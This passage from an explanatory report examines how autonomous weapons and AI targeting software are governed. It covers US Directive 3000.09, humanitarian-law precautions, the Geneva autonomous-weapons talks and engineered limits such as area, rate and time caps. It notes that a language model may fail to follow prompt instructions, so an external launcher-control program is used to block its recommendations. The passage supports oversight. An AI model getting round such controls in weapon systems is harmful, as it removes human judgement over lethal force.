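| Jensen | Software proposes | Software proposes, a person decides | Person |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Software | Software could choose within the commander's limits | Person |
| Campaigners and the ICRC | Software, within limits | A person chooses human targets; software may choose some objects | Person |
| Lacey, if AGI arrives | Software | Software | Person |

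None of these proposals would let a machine choose the aim of a war. They differ mainly on how targets should be chosen, and on whether limits that a commander sets in advance can replace a judgement about each attack. Such limits can replace much of that judgement at sea or in the air, where software can recognise most targets by type and few civilians are nearby. They are a poor substitute in a town, where whether a building is a lawful target may depend on who entered it that morning.

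### Autonomous Warfare Command

A four-star officer will lead the newest American headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, although its name could suggest that machines will be in charge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command, which will bring together the forces' scattered drone programmes, on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the headquarters to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The army, navy and other services will each set up a subordinate command for it, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

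The Pentagon's approved mission is to work with industry to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers, and to win "the cost exchange" with an enemy. The services must also create career fields for robotics. These are tasks for people, and the mission statement gives software no authority over targets.

A new command of this rank needs legislation, but the memo Vincent obtained adds that the defense secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act. The command may still affect how much the forces delegate to software, because a headquarters that buys thousands of drones will need either many more operators or software that lets each operator supervise more drones.

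### American rules

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The design of such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not specify a number of minutes or a fixed procedure for this. It also does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

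Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. The deputy defense secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Some supervised weapons are exempt, including those that protect a crewed ship or base from sudden missile attacks. The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to finish its engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for further instructions.

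A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous and normally needs no senior review. The classification doesn't depend on how carefully the operator selected the targets, so adding a hurried human approval could move a system into the category with lighter rules.

The directive applies only to weapons. It covers a semi-autonomous weapon that finds and ranks targets for its operator, but probably not software that drafts campaign plans or a separate program such as Maven, which recommends targets for many different weapons.

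For advisory software, newer policy is mainly about faster deployment. The January 2026 AI strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board. Kane and Chaudhry report that the board can waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also says AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but Kane and Chaudhry find no funding in it for that work. They report that neither document sets out which decisions a person must make.

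A supplier can set its own limits through its contract. In May the Pentagon cleared more suppliers for its most secret networks, after a dispute with Anthropic over the limits the company tried to enforce on how Claude is used. The Pentagon now depends less on any company that insists on restrictions.

Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the department to report any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports, until 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves or deploys. The 2025 act also makes it US policy that AI must not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress can learn from these reports that the rules for weapons have changed, but not how quickly officers approve Maven's recommendations.

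### Precautions under humanitarian law

International humanitarian law covers the decision to attack, whatever software contributed to it. The main text on precautions is Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must:

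- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one
- choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or keep it to a minimum
- refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage
- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

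The duty to verify a target is the most important rule for advisory software, because an officer cannot meet it merely by pointing to a recommendation. It also becomes stricter as technology improves, because it depends on what is feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances. If a program can compare an old picture of a target with a new one in two minutes, a headquarters will find it harder to argue that it had no time to check. A new picture was almost certainly feasible for the base next to the school in Minab, because it was a fixed site that had been on a list for years.

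The same flexibility makes the law hard to use as a design rule. It sets no minimum review time, and courts or investigators usually apply it after people have died. Autonomous weapons add another problem, because a person may decide to use one hours before it finds a target. That person can verify at noon that an area contains only military vehicles, but may not know whether a bus will arrive at three.

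### What Geneva agreed

The talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Government experts met formally for 30 days over three years to work on the elements of a possible agreement about autonomous weapons, and adopted a report in September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, their chair said the report describes what these weapons are and requires control and human judgement to ensure that their use complies with the law.

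Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that the report is not binding and that Washington wanted flexibility on human judgement. Late changes also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). These properties matter because a commander who sets limits in advance must be able to predict what the weapon will do within them, and an investigator needs a record of what it did.

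Governments also read the central phrase differently. Earlier drafts had "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while the September report has "control and human judgment". In United Nations transcripts, Greece accepts the new wording because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, and Türkiye says that the phrase does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods. The phrase could therefore cover both an officer who approves each strike and a commander who sets an area and a time limit and then lets the weapon choose its targets.

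The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December working draft, described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without a person stepping in. A network of three programs that separately find targets, match weapons to them and send orders could fit this definition. But the network would probably fall outside it if a person approved each order, even hurriedly.

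On 21 November 2026 the member states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. Their previous mandate was only to formulate elements of one (United Nations, 2025). The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations refused "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may recommend that the result become a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026), but the mandate leaves the instrument's legal force open.

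Counts of support for binding rules vary because they measure different things. By September, 76 states had backed a move to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. In October, 163 states supported a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which includes countries outside the convention. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, and under the consensus rule their opposition can block one even if most members support it. A binding protocol by the end of 2028 therefore looks unlikely unless one or both change their position. Other states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines, but it would not bind states that did not join.

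| Rule | Legal force | Weapons | Advisory software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Pentagon policy, with waivers | Yes | No, unless it is part of a weapon |
| January 2026 AI strategy and Memorandum 11 | Executive policy | Yes, where they use AI | Yes, but mainly to speed up its adoption |
| Defence authorisation acts for 2024 and 2025 | Statute, mostly reporting duties | Yes | Hardly, apart from a policy statement on nuclear weapons |
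| Humanitarian law on precautions | Binding | Yes | Yes, when it contributes to an attack |
| Geneva report of September 2026 | None | Yes | No |

### Limits inside the system

Engineers can also build limits into the network. An instruction in a language model's prompt is the weakest form, because the model may misinterpret or fail to follow it. A separate program that controls the launcher is much better, since it can block a launch order whatever the model recommends. Only a few named people should be able to change that program's settings.

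Limits on area and time give the software fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose armed drones search 100 square kilometres for missile launchers for six hours, and two civilian lorries enter each square kilometre every hour. The software examines about 1,200 lorries. If it mistakes one in 200 for a launcher, it will select about six of them. If the commander allows only 25 square kilometres and one hour, the software examines 50 lorries and the expected number of mistakes falls to 0.25. But the limits also let some launchers escape. If the smaller area is a square five kilometres wide, a launcher driving from its centre at 40 kilometres per hour can leave it in less than four minutes.

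An area limit also depends on the drone estimating its position accurately. In the earlier spoofing example, a slow drift moved a vehicle's estimated position by 1,200 metres in ten minutes without triggering an alarm. A drone with that error could attack well outside its permitted area. If the commander keeps a margin of 1,200 metres inside every edge, only about 27 per cent of the square remains usable.

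The ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature limits the type of target. It suits software fairly well, because a tank is military wherever it stands and a camera can often recognise one. A house becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use, and a picture of its roof shows little about any of these. But the restriction works only if targets are labelled correctly. The targeting database listed the school in Minab as part of a naval base, so the strike would have passed this check.

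Limiting the rate of attacks limits the damage a fault can do before somebody notices it. If people need 20 minutes to notice and stop a faulty classifier, a network that attacks 42 targets an hour makes 14 attacks in that time, while one capped at six an hour makes two. A cap is sensible for planned strikes but dangerous for air defence, where an enemy could use a few cheap decoys to exhaust the allowance and then fire the real missiles. For interceptors, it would be safer to raise an alarm when the rate of fire is unusual than to block the next launch.

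Permission can also expire. A drone might have authority to attack for 30 minutes and then need to renew it, which would stop a forgotten or disconnected machine from fighting on. An enemy could exploit this by jamming the link. Interference in the Gulf typically lasted three to four hours, so drones with 30-minute permissions would have been unable to attack for most of that time. A force hunting launchers in another country can tolerate that, but a battery protecting a city probably needs a longer permission with a narrower range of targets.

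For advisory software, it is more useful to limit the age of the evidence. A staff could block any planned strike whose newest picture is older than, say, 30 days until a person has looked at a fresh one. The rule needs no AI, and it would have stopped the Minab strike if the report of seven-year-old imagery is correct. Satellites would first have to supply the new pictures. If each check then took ten minutes and all 1,000 targets of an opening day needed one, 20 officers would be busy for a little over eight hours, which is a small delay when the attacker chooses when to start the campaign.

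An abort command is useful only if the weapon can still receive it and someone is still looking for a reason to send it. A cruise missile that flies for an hour leaves time for both if it has a working link, but an interceptor in its last second does not. If headquarters approves a strike and moves straight on to the next target, it loses much of the benefit of being able to abort. One officer should therefore keep watching the target until the weapon arrives, with the authority to call it off without asking anyone. Planners also have to choose where an aborted missile will come down.
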